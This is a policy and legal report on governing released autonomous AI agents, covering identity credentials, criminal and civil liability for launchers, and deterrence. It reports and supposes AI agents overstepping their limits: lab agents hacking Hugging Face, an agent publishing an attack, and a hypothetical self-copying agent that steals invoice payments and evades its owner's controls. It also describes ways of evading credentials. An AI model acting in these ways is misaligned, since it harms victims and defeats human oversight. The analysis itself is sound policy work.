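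Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, argues that nobody yet has the technical means to govern agents as Warner's draft specifies. The draft depends, for example, on reliable records of what an agent did and why, but an agent's own account of its reasoning isn't reliable enough. She thinks legal requirements could push the technology forward if the institutions to enforce them existed.

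Estonia has scaled back its plan for identifying AI agents. On 17 June, Prime Minister Kristen Michal announced that the country would create "AI ID codes" for agents acting for people, companies or organisations, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). By September, Anni Lehari, the head of the state's AI agent project, had said that agents would not get personal identification codes. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reports that she described the announcement as a communications tactic.

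The bill that followed would let a private person register one extra code for an agent, and a central database would show which agent acts for whom. Companies would have to wait to register agents, and nobody would be required to register or to ask for a code. Cybernetica, which helped build Estonia's digital government, submitted 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration achieves nothing unless the agent can also authenticate itself as securely as an Estonian ID card allows. He said security would fall across the whole system if people gave all their powers to a weaker tool.

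The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replied that the technical work was being done in parallel and that the law would do no harm if the scheme turned out to be unworkable. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that no ministry approved the bill by the October deadline. The government still hoped to send it to parliament by early November.

| Scheme | Status | Who must register | What it records | An agent without a credential |
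|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/Z 185-2026 | Guidance since June 2026, with mandatory codes planned | Nobody yet | A unique code, an account, credentials and a description of what the agent can do | Can't deal with agents that follow the standard |
| United States, AI AGENT Act | Introduced in the Senate in July 2026 | Anyone whose agent uses a large platform's agent interface | The provider's registration and the agent's actions for its user | The platform may refuse it |
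| Estonia, agent codes | Draft bill, heavily criticised in October 2026 | Nobody | One code, linked to a private person | Nothing changes |

There is little evidence that anyone relies on these credentials. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report that agents in key industries received more than 2,000 codes at a July conference in Beijing. For comparison, the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used the message board behind the Hugging Face attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Chinese figure counts only the codes issued, so it doesn't show how many services check them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published before all three plans, described frameworks for identifying agents as being at an early stage.

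### Why would anyone register a harmful agent?

One objection to these three plans is that someone who releases a harmful agent won't register it. Dana gains nothing from a credential that leads back to her if she expects her agent to threaten people, and none of the plans would require her to get one just to run the agent.

Supporters can reply that credentials work by excluding agents that lack them. If banks, shops and code-sharing sites all refused unidentified agents, Dana could release hers, but it wouldn't be able to do much. The sites wouldn't have to work out which agents were harmful or who had launched them. RubyGems could have turned away only the unidentified agents and limited how many accounts each person could open, instead of closing sign-ups to everyone. Exclusion would also stop an escaped agent that had nobody to vouch for it.

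This is a good reply for services where the check is hard to avoid, but a determined launcher can get around it in several ways, such as using someone else's credential. Binding Agent ID makes a stolen agent key harder to misuse, because the thief can't run different code under the same identifier. But as Lin and colleagues describe it, registering a new agent requires only the owner's signature, so a thief with the owner's key could apparently register a malicious agent in the owner's name.

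A launcher could also pay someone to register the agent for them. That person would pass every check, including the face check, and investigators would trace the agent to them instead of the launcher. Estonia's limit of one agent per person would at least make this expensive on a large scale, since thirty agents would need thirty people. Ramil and colleagues propose tying collateral to an agent's actions, which would give whoever put up the money a reason not to register agents for strangers. The issuer could still revoke a rented credential, which would exclude the agent even though tracing had failed.

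People who launch agents can also avoid services that check credentials. The German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board was nearly abandoned, so probably nobody would have installed a credential check there. In July, the UN's telecommunications agency launched a group on trust and identity for agents, backed by 54 governments. But Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that standards can define how an agent authenticates itself, while only governments can require anyone to use them. Even a law would cover only some of the world's websites, and an agent can send threats with little more than an email account.

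The hardest problem is that an agent can pretend to be a person. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Warner's bill doesn't address an agent that controls its user's browser and visits a platform as the user. ERR News describes an Estonian e-resident who already works this way. He has Claude deal with the tax authority and manage his bank accounts, and only occasionally enters the security codes himself. The bank sees a customer who has logged in correctly. A site can check for signs of automation, but someone who releases an agent on purpose can solve puzzles and enter codes for it.

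A site that wants to keep out unidentified agents may have to ask every visitor to prove they are human. That would affect many people who have never used an agent, including those with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers and dissidents. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide a visitor's name from the site, but the credential's issuer still knows it and may have to disclose it to a government.

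South Korea tried a similar scheme for human users. From 2007, it required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, after finding no clear fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites.

Identity checks can also shut out the wrong people when the system can't tell who a rule applies to. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update.

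Exclusion is most practical at banks, exchanges and government portals, which already identify their customers. These services matter when an agent tries to earn or steal money. Exclusion is least practical on open forums, where identity checks would do the most harm to privacy and anonymous speech. MJ Rathbun published its attack on a blog, and Dana's agent sends its threats through a site that anyone can join. Credentials would do little to stop either agent unless such sites stopped allowing anonymous accounts.

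### What happens when the agent copies itself

A website may not learn much from an agent's credential if the agent can start a hundred copies of itself. The copies could share the original credential, receive new ones that list the original as their parent, or have none.

If copies of an agent share one credential, revoking it shuts them all out, and its use on forty machines at once is good reason for suspicion, but nobody can tell which copy did what. If each copy has its own credential, signed by its parent and with narrower limits, an investigator can follow the signatures back to the person who deployed the original agent, and the issuer can revoke one branch of copies or all of them. A copy without a credential can't enter services that check for one, but it also carries nothing that leads back to that person.

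Current proposals mostly leave open how to treat copies of an agent. China's rule of one code per agent suggests that each copy needs its own registration. In Estonia, where each person gets one agent, a second copy would have to share the first one's code or have none. Warner's draft bars an agent from passing its authority to another agent unless the user has expressly allowed it, in which case the second agent has the same duties. But the wording may cover only agents that another entity operates, which would exclude copies that the user's own agent starts on the user's behalf.

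In Binding Agent ID, an exact copy of an agent has the same program, configuration and owner, so it has the same identifier. To start a new session, the copy would need a face match from its owner, who may not be present. It could apparently avoid this by continuing the original's chain of proofs. Each proof shows that the previous step was valid, but doesn't rule out another copy having continued from the same step. Two copies could then present different histories that both pass the check.

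Ramil and colleagues argue that a central registrar is poorly suited to agents that people can clone or retire at machine speed, and they prefer identifiers that agents generate for themselves. An agent can easily generate any number of these, so they are useful for containment only if each one must also be linked to a verified person.

Short expiry dates on credentials could help with agents whose launchers have stopped watching. If a credential lasted a week and only Dana could renew it, then within a week of her losing interest, her agent and all its copies would lose access to services that check credentials. No one would have to find her or even notice the threats. But a launcher who wanted the agent to carry on alone could give it the means to renew the credential, and the copies could still use any service that doesn't require one.

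## Legal liability and prosecution of the launcher

After investigators identify the launcher, a prosecutor or victim still has to show that the launcher is legally responsible for what the agent did. The agent itself can't stand trial because AI systems aren't legal persons, as Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'* explains. A criminal case against the launcher can lead to prison, but it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including proof of what the launcher knew or intended. In a civil case, a victim seeks compensation or a court order and only has to show that their account is more likely true than not. Proof of carelessness is often enough.

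### What a prosecutor has to prove

Most crimes consist of a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, as Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, requires a different state of mind for each offence. This table covers the offences most likely to involve an agent, based on GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*.

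| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm | Longest usual sentence, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in and obtaining information | Intentional | None required | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit |
| Breaking in to further a fraud | Knowing | Intent to defraud | 5 years |
| Sending code or a command that damages a computer | Knowingly sent | Intentional | 10 years |
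| Breaking in and recklessly causing damage | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years |
| Breaking in and causing damage and loss | Intentional | None required | 1 year |

The 10-year sentence, and the 5-year sentence for reckless damage, apply only when the harm passes certain thresholds, such as $5,000 in losses.

Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Under this law, recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the break-in. A person who breaks in on purpose can be guilty of recklessly causing damage, but someone who releases an agent knowing it might break in somewhere hasn't clearly committed any of these offences.

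Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The Department of Justice's charging policy, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, suggests several kinds of evidence, including a technical barrier, a written warning, and the defendant's own words. When an agent gained the access, a warning sent to the launcher proves much more than a barrier, which proves little because the launcher may never have seen it.

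Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face break-in would read like an indictment that included a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But the law doesn't allow that substitution. A company can be held responsible for a crime that an employee commits on the job because courts attribute the employee's guilty mind to the company. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubts that courts are ready to find intent in anything that isn't human (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*).

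### Why a deliberate release is easier to charge

The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sorts cases by how much the user asked for. If the user orders a break-in, the agent is a tool and the relevant intent is the user's. Federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, so it is no defence that the agent itself cannot be guilty. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, intent is very hard to prove. Many cases will fall between these two, where a user gives a vague instruction to an agent known to be good at hacking.

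The laboratories' incidents are closest to the unanticipated kind. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the existing Act. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees, arguing that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do. However, a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without knowing that a particular agent will.

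Someone who releases an agent on purpose is easier to charge because they can't claim it got out by accident, and their instructions and payments help show what they wanted. But a deliberate release doesn't prove that they intended a crime, since they may only have told the agent to earn money. In September 2026, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). That approach covers a launcher who orders a theft but not one who doesn't care whether the agent steals.

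Prosecutors could try to fill this gap with the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that people can count as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. It was a civil case, but the court borrowed the rule from criminal law.

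Failing to read an agent's messages wouldn't by itself amount to wilful blindness, because the launcher must also have suspected something and avoided confirming it. An instruction such as "you respond, dont ask me", which MJ Rathbun's launcher gave, would be much stronger evidence of wilful blindness if it came after complaints about crimes. Even then, wilful blindness normally substitutes only for knowledge, and a fraud charge also requires an intent to defraud.

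As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over a crime that an AI agent committed without orders. The FBI had announced no investigation of the laboratories by 24 September, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, found no criminal charges over OpenAI's agents by 13 October. In June, the White House ordered prosecutors to prioritize hacking that involves AI, but Alston & Bird point out that the order didn't extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

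### A fraud that nobody ordered

Suppose Dana releases another agent, tells it to earn as much money as it can and lets it copy itself. The agent starts a copy, which starts a second, which starts a third. The third copy finds a password for a software company's billing system and replaces the payment details on the invoices with its own wallet address. Forty customers pay $1,500 each before anyone notices, so the copy takes $60,000. Dana didn't ask for the theft and doesn't know that the third copy exists.

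If Dana had changed the invoices herself, she would probably have committed the hacking law's fraud offence and wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. To convict her for what the copy did, a prosecutor has to prove that she caused the fraud and had the necessary intent.

The causal link is still fairly strong after three generations of copies. Without Dana's release, there would have been no third copy. The law also requires that the result not be too remote from her act. Another person's free and informed choice can break the causal link, but a copy isn't a person, so its choice to steal probably wouldn't. The link is weaker if a stranger hijacked the copy, or if the copies had rewritten themselves until little of Dana's original program remained. Qu and colleagues expect changes of this kind to make it increasingly hard to trace harm to a particular human in a legally meaningful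 way.

Intent is much harder to prove. It has to be Dana's own, and wanting a profit isn't the same as wanting to cheat someone. Each generation also makes it less likely that she knew what the newest copy was doing. No court has decided a case like this, but the likely strength of each claim depends on what investigators find:

| What the evidence shows | Criminal fraud charge | Civil claim |
|---|---|---|
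| Dana told the agent to steal | Strong | Strong |
| Victims of earlier copies complained, and Dana told the agent to stop forwarding complaints | Arguable, with wilful blindness as evidence of knowledge | Strong |
| Dana told it to earn money and never checked on it | Weak | Arguable |
| Dana banned fraud, limited spending and checked daily, but the copy evaded her controls | Very weak | Weak |

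If Dana read about the invoices in the fifth week and kept collecting a share of the copy's earnings, a prosecutor could charge her for what she did with the money from then on, and would have much less trouble proving knowledge. A launcher who takes no income and never looks at the agent again doesn't create this evidence, so a careless experimenter may be harder to convict than someone who releases an agent for profit.

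### What the victims could claim

The customers' most obvious claim is negligence. They would have to show that Dana owed them a duty of care, that she was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and that this caused a loss she should have foreseen. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) stress in *Law at the Speed of AI* that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. The customers therefore wouldn't have to show that Dana could have predicted altered invoices. It might be enough to show that an unsupervised agent with orders to make money could be expected to take some of it dishonestly.

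Published warnings would make it easier to argue that a launcher could have foreseen an agent's crimes. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that an agent pursuing revenue may discover that illegal work pays better, even if its launcher had a harmless purpose. Lawyers in The Indian Express article *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* expect foreseeability to become easier to argue as break-ins become more frequent.

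A negligence claim may fail in this case, however, because American courts often reject such claims between strangers when the victim lost only money. The customers might do better to sue for unjust enrichment, which could recover any of the stolen money that reached Dana even if she wasn't careless. The hacking law also lets victims sue, but they have to prove a violation, which again means proving intent. They generally need losses of at least $5,000 and must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The law also rules out claims for negligently designed software.

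Dana couldn't defend herself by saying the software acted alone. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that under an influential summary of American agency law, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to treat its chatbot as separately responsible for what it told a customer.

California has put this principle into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't use its autonomy as a defence in a civil case. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* notes that they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else shared the blame. In California, Dana couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the third copy stole autonomously, but she could argue that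 she couldn't have foreseen the theft.

### Liability without fault

Under product liability law, a victim can often win by proving that a product was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. Victims usually bring these claims against a company that made or sold the product. Dana sold nothing, so such a claim would be more useful to the customers against the company that supplied the model or the agent software. American courts are still working out whether AI counts as a product. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes a bill that would classify AI systems as products nationwide.

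The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date.

The directive wouldn't help Dana's victims much. Individuals can claim compensation under it for injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial losses, and businesses can't claim at all. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could include the framework a hobbyist uses to run an agent.

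Lawmakers could go further and make launchers strictly liable, so that victims wouldn't have to prove fault or a defect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) describes a workshop where participants worried that foreseeability and the "reasonable person" standard would be hard to apply to systems that act partly on their own. They favoured deciding in advance who is responsible for each stage of an agent's lifecycle, so that everyone could price the risk and take precautions. Blycha and colleagues object that strict liability could discourage people from using agents at all if they couldn't practically manage or insure against the risk.

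The law on dangerous animals offers a model. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked is responsible for what it does. American law generally goes further and holds the keeper liable for injuries even if the cage was locked. If courts treated autonomous agents the same way, Dana's daily checks and spending limits would no longer protect her. But this rule covers physical harm, so it would need to be extended to stolen money.

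### The Hawley–Murphy bill and the cases against laboratories

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, meant to fill the gap in the hacking law. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to build reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

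The bill could make a launcher like Dana much easier to charge, because a prosecutor would no longer have to prove that she intended a break-in. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley says the bill targets users who knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes. It is less clear whether Dana "runs" a third-generation copy she has never heard of. The bill deals with hacking, so it wouldn't cover a copy that cheated people by email without breaking into anything.

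Congress had not passed the bill by 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. Bailey also questions whether a change aimed at AI would help, since laws of this kind are supposed to apply to any technology.

For now, the legal action is against companies. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman. California also sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. These are civil cases, and how the courts define adequate care could later affect private launchers.

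### Launchers in other countries

In May 2000, a computer worm spread around the world in emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU". It sent itself to everyone in each victim's address book, so it spread without further help from its author. Investigators traced it to Manila within days, partly because it used email accounts in the Philippines to collect stolen passwords. They soon identified Onel de Guzman, a computer student, as a suspect.

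When Onel de Guzman released the ILOVEYOU worm in May 2000, the Philippines had no law against releasing such a program. Prosecutors tried to charge him under a law about credit cards and other access devices, but dropped the case in August. The country had passed a computer crime law in June, too late to apply to him. The United States couldn't extradite him either, since extradition normally requires that the act be a crime in both countries. About twenty years later, he admitted to the journalist Geoff White that he had written the worm.

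Many countries have since closed this gap for deliberate hacking. In 2018 the Philippines joined the Budapest Convention, an international treaty that only requires its members to criminalize intentional hacking. If the United States made it a crime to release an agent recklessly, a launcher in a country without a similar offence might be as hard to extradite as de Guzman was. The American hacking law covers foreign computers that affect American commerce, but it doesn't let American police make arrests abroad, and some countries refuse to extradite their own citizens.

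Prosecutors have more success abroad with familiar crimes. In November 2026, they announced charges in New York against three people from Spain, Britain, Israel and the United Arab Emirates who allegedly used AI to imitate executives' voices and faces and stole about $129 million (The Korea Times, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs, attorneys*, 2026). All three had been arrested by September. The case doesn't depend on what an AI intended, because the defendants allegedly made the calls themselves. Prosecutors say one used a handwritten script to impersonate lawyers.

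### Launchers who can't pay

A victim can win in court and still receive nothing. Dana may own little besides a laptop, and liability insurance usually excludes deliberate crimes. In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office reported that offenders owed $110 billion in restitution from federal cases, and that officials considered $100 billion of it uncollectible because the offenders couldn't pay.

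Victims will therefore look for a defendant who can pay, such as the model provider. One leading provider's terms make business customers solely responsible for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Those terms may decide whether the provider or the customer bears a loss, but they don't normally bind a victim who never agreed to them. The victim still has to prove that the provider did something wrong.

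The stolen money may also be in the copy's own wallet. A court that convicts someone under the hacking law must order them to give up the proceeds. The US government can also sue the property itself, as it did over stolen cryptocurrency in *United States v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts* (2020). But it generally has to show that the money came from a crime. If no human intended the fraud, anyone contesting the seizure could argue that legally there was no crime.

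### Limited legal personality for agents

Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal personality, similar to a company's, so that courts can reach their assets. An agent could be a defendant, pay fines and be required to carry insurance or post a bond, but it wouldn't gain human-like rights. The forty customers could then sue the third copy and claim the money in its wallet without proving what Dana knew.

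The main objection is that launchers could use the agent to avoid liability. The owners of a company normally lose only what they invested in it. If the same rule applied to agents, a launcher could start thirty copies of one with $200 each, collect their profits and leave victims to sue whichever copy had robbed them, which might have no money left. Courts can sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, but only after a claimant proves that the owners abused the corporate form. Qu and colleagues would therefore keep the people behind an agent liable too, especially if they left out required safeguards.

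Legal personality also wouldn't make a judgment easier to enforce. An agent may ignore a court order, so a token issuer or a host would still have to freeze its money or shut down its server, and courts can already order those companies to do this. Compulsory insurance or a bond would be more useful, since the money would be set aside before any harm occurred. But as with identity schemes, a launcher who wants to stay hidden has little reason to sign up, so victims would probably have no policy to claim on.

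## Whether the threat of punishment deters launchers

Even if prosecutors rarely convict a launcher and victims recover little, the law would still be useful if it discouraged people from releasing dangerous agents. Whether it does depends on what potential launchers expect to happen to them.

### The economic model of deterrence

The standard model comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, he assumes that a person commits an offence when they expect to get more out of it than out of anything else they could do with the same time and money. If we put everything in dollars and ignore attitudes to risk, a person refrains when

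p × F > G,

where p is the chance of punishment, F is what the punishment would cost them, and G is what they gain from the offence.

Suppose Dana expects to make $20,000 from an agent that she knows will have to break the law. If she is punished, she keeps the money but spends two years in prison, which she would pay $200,000 to avoid. She breaks even when the chance of punishment is 10%.

| Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | What Dana does | Sentence needed to deter her |
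|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | Launches | More than 20 years |
| 30% | $60,000 | Refrains | More than 8 months |

Tracing somebody is only the first step towards punishing them. If investigators identify 30% of launchers, the police can reach half of those, prosecutors charge half of the ones within reach, and courts convict 80% of the people charged, the chance of punishment is

0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 6%.

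Dana's expected penalty is then $12,000, and she launches.

The model also assumes that she plans to commit an offence. If she only wants the agent to fix bugs for a fee and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will commit a crime she could go to prison for, even a 30% chance of punishment for that crime gives an expected penalty of only 0.05 × 0.30 × $200,000 = $3,000. People who underestimate what their agents might do are therefore hard to deter, even with good policing.

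### Certainty and severity

In this simple model, lawmakers can make up for a low chance of punishment with a harsher sentence. But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin came to a similar conclusion in a 2013 review of the evidence. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises his finding that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Even a very harsh sentence does little to deter offenders who think they will probably get away with it.

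In the 2017 essay *Deterrence*, Nagin narrows this to the certainty of arrest. There is much less evidence that a higher chance of conviction or prison after arrest deters people. One possible reason is that people who are arrested can lose their jobs and their families' respect whatever the court decides.

He relies on five studies of the threat of prison. One was a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of a short stay in prison made people much more likely to pay overdue fines. Another was a study of California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. They were arrested about 20% less often than a similar group with one such conviction. The other three studies found no convincing effect. In one of them, young men surveyed as they reached the age at which adult courts would try them thought their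 chance of going to jail for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but they didn't clearly commit fewer crimes.

Nagin concludes that lengthening short prison sentences can deter people, but lengthening already long ones adds little or no deterrence. A 20-year sentence for releasing a harmful agent would therefore probably not make up for there being only a 1% chance of punishment.

In *Perceptual Deterrence*, Tyler (2025) ranks the speed of punishment behind its certainty but ahead of its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, because few researchers have measured its effect and some people would rather get a punishment over with. If speed does matter, taking months to trace a launcher, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents, would weaken deterrence even if investigators always found the launcher.

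Deterrence also depends on the risk people perceive, which may have little to do with the real risk. *Arrested Development* (2016), by the criminologists Justin Pickett and Sean Roche, questions whether the two are closely linked and suggests that people may judge their risk by intuition. *Police and Crime* (Blomberg, 2016) introduces the debate that followed and describes the evidence as conflicting. If Pickett and Roche are right, a better tracing system might deter nobody until potential launchers heard about it and believed it worked.

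### How often computer crime leads to arrest

Nobody has a reliable arrest rate for computer crime, because many victims don't report it and some never notice it. In 2018, the American think tank Third Way estimated that about 3 in every 1,000 incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. It put the figure closer to 1 in 2,000 after allowing for unreported incidents.

Those estimates are per incident, so they understate the risk to a repeat offender. If each incident carried an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, someone responsible for 100 incidents would have a 26% chance of being arrested at least once. The real figure would be lower for someone who hides well, since the same precautions protect them every time. Still, an agent that breaks the law every day for months gives the police many more chances to find its launcher than a single break-in would.

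### Police action against denial-of-service services

The closest evidence on whether police action discourages this sort of offence comes from the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month. Buying an attack, like launching an agent, takes little money or skill. Researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and elsewhere have measured how the number of attacks changed after the police acted.

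Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used decoy servers that attackers tried to enlist in their attacks, which let the researchers count attacks around the world. They modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019 as

log(expected attacks) = baseline + trend + season + δ,

where δ is the effect of a police action or other disruption while it lasts. The percentage change is e^δ − 1. After an FBI operation in December 2018, for example, δ was −0.393, so attacks were about 32% below the level the model would otherwise have predicted.

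In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) used a similar model to study two later waves of seizures. They compared attack counts from a security company, the booters' own websites and two networks of decoys. They also recorded visits to the seized sites and read what users and operators wrote on forums and Telegram.

| Action | Change in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
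|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the attack software Mirai, alongside other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
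| Police seize 48 booters, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| Police seize 11 booters, May 2023 | No clear change | None |

The table probably makes police action look slightly more effective than it was. Collier and colleagues found the drops in attacks first and then matched them to events, so some of the matches may be coincidences. Attacks sometimes fall around Christmas anyway, and Vu and colleagues think the figures may overstate the effect of the December 2022 seizures.

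Few operators went to jail. The police arrested seven people when they seized the 48 booters in 2022, and three when they seized another 27 in December 2024. Of the 48 services, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and the other 23 stayed closed. All 11 seized in May 2023 returned. But the sites that returned drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, and the day after the first seizures, one operator wrote that the income was too risky to rely on. Attacks still recovered, perhaps because customers had moved to new services.

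Collier and colleagues found that court cases had no consistent effect from country to country, but warnings did better. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets, which had been rising, levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but attacks on British targets began rising again a few months after it ended.

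Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked by contradicting many customers' belief that booting was harmless and more or less legal, rather than by making people recalculate their chances of arrest. A warning on the download page of an agent framework might influence hobbyists in the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Which launchers a penalty can reach

Companies are the easiest to threaten with punishment because they have assets, customers and a public address. Since the AI laboratories didn't mean their agents to escape, the threat of a penalty would mainly push them to test and monitor more carefully. The threat would have less effect on a company that expected to earn more from moving fast than it would pay in fines.

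Hobbyists also have a lot to lose, and one with a job and a family might be horrified by a visit from the police. According to Nagin's 2013 review, as quoted on the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), novices and people who have never offended see a higher chance of punishment than experienced offenders do. But hobbyists often don't expect their agent to hurt anyone, so they may never think about the penalty.

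Criminals who release agents for profit do consider the risk of punishment, but hiding may cost them less than giving up. If Dana could reduce her chance of punishment from 30% to 1% by spending $500 on separate accounts and a false name, her expected penalty would fall by $58,000. Fear of punishment would then make her harder to find without making her less likely to launch. Criminals also become bolder each time they escape punishment, because they perceive less risk. Some booter operators did quit, which suggests that some criminals can still be frightened off, particularly if they weren't making much money.

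Ideologues value something other than money. Someone who believes that agents deserve independence, or who wants to hurt as many people as possible, may be willing to go to prison for it. In Becker's terms, their gain, G, can be larger than any penalty a court could impose. Some might even welcome a trial for the publicity. Taking away the means, for instance by cutting off the agent's model or server, can work however much punishment they are willing to accept.

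States are the hardest launchers to punish because they can protect the people who work for them. On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Two days later, the FBI blamed North Korea and a hacking group it calls TraderTraitor. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) reports that two private firms had reached the same conclusion within a day. Attribution was fast, but it didn't lead to an arrest. IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) reports that the FBI identified no individuals. President Trump publicly doubted that anyone knew it was North Korea, according to Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026).

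The Record's *FBI attributes largest crypto hack of 2024 to North Korea’s TraderTraitor* (2024) reports that the FBI blamed the TraderTraitor group for stealing $308 million from the Japanese platform DMM. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI blamed the same group for a much larger theft. Different people may have carried out the two thefts, but publicly blaming the group did not prevent another theft attributed to it.

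The response recovered some of the money. Tether, Circle and other companies helped freeze close to $3 billion within the first day, before the FBI publicly named anyone. The FBI then listed 628 addresses and asked cryptocurrency businesses to block payments connected to them. If a state released an agent that depended on money, freezing the agent's funds would similarly do more than identifying its launcher.

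### Fewer releases, or none

Qu and colleagues argue that legal liability won't prevent people from releasing self-sustaining agents. The threat of liability works best when the authorities can identify an owner and hold them to account for as long as the agent runs, but these agents can keep running after their owner is no longer involved. Releasing one is also cheap, so legal risk may not stop experimenters, ideologues and malicious people. In their view, regulation may reduce the number of agents released by people who follow the rules, but anonymous releases will continue.

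Deterrence can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), by Cambridge researchers, makes this case for booters, which are denial-of-service attack services for hire. It says it would be a win if booters went from being casual tools for teenagers to niche services for committed criminals. If most potential launchers of AI agents are curious or careless, the threat of punishment could prevent most releases even if it deterred no determined criminals.

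Qu and colleagues reply that rare agents can still matter a great deal, as early malware and botnets did. Which side is right depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 people a year would release an agent if nothing deterred them, and each agent had a 1% chance of spreading beyond anyone's control.

| Share of people deterred | Releases a year | Expected number that spread out of control | Chance of at least one |
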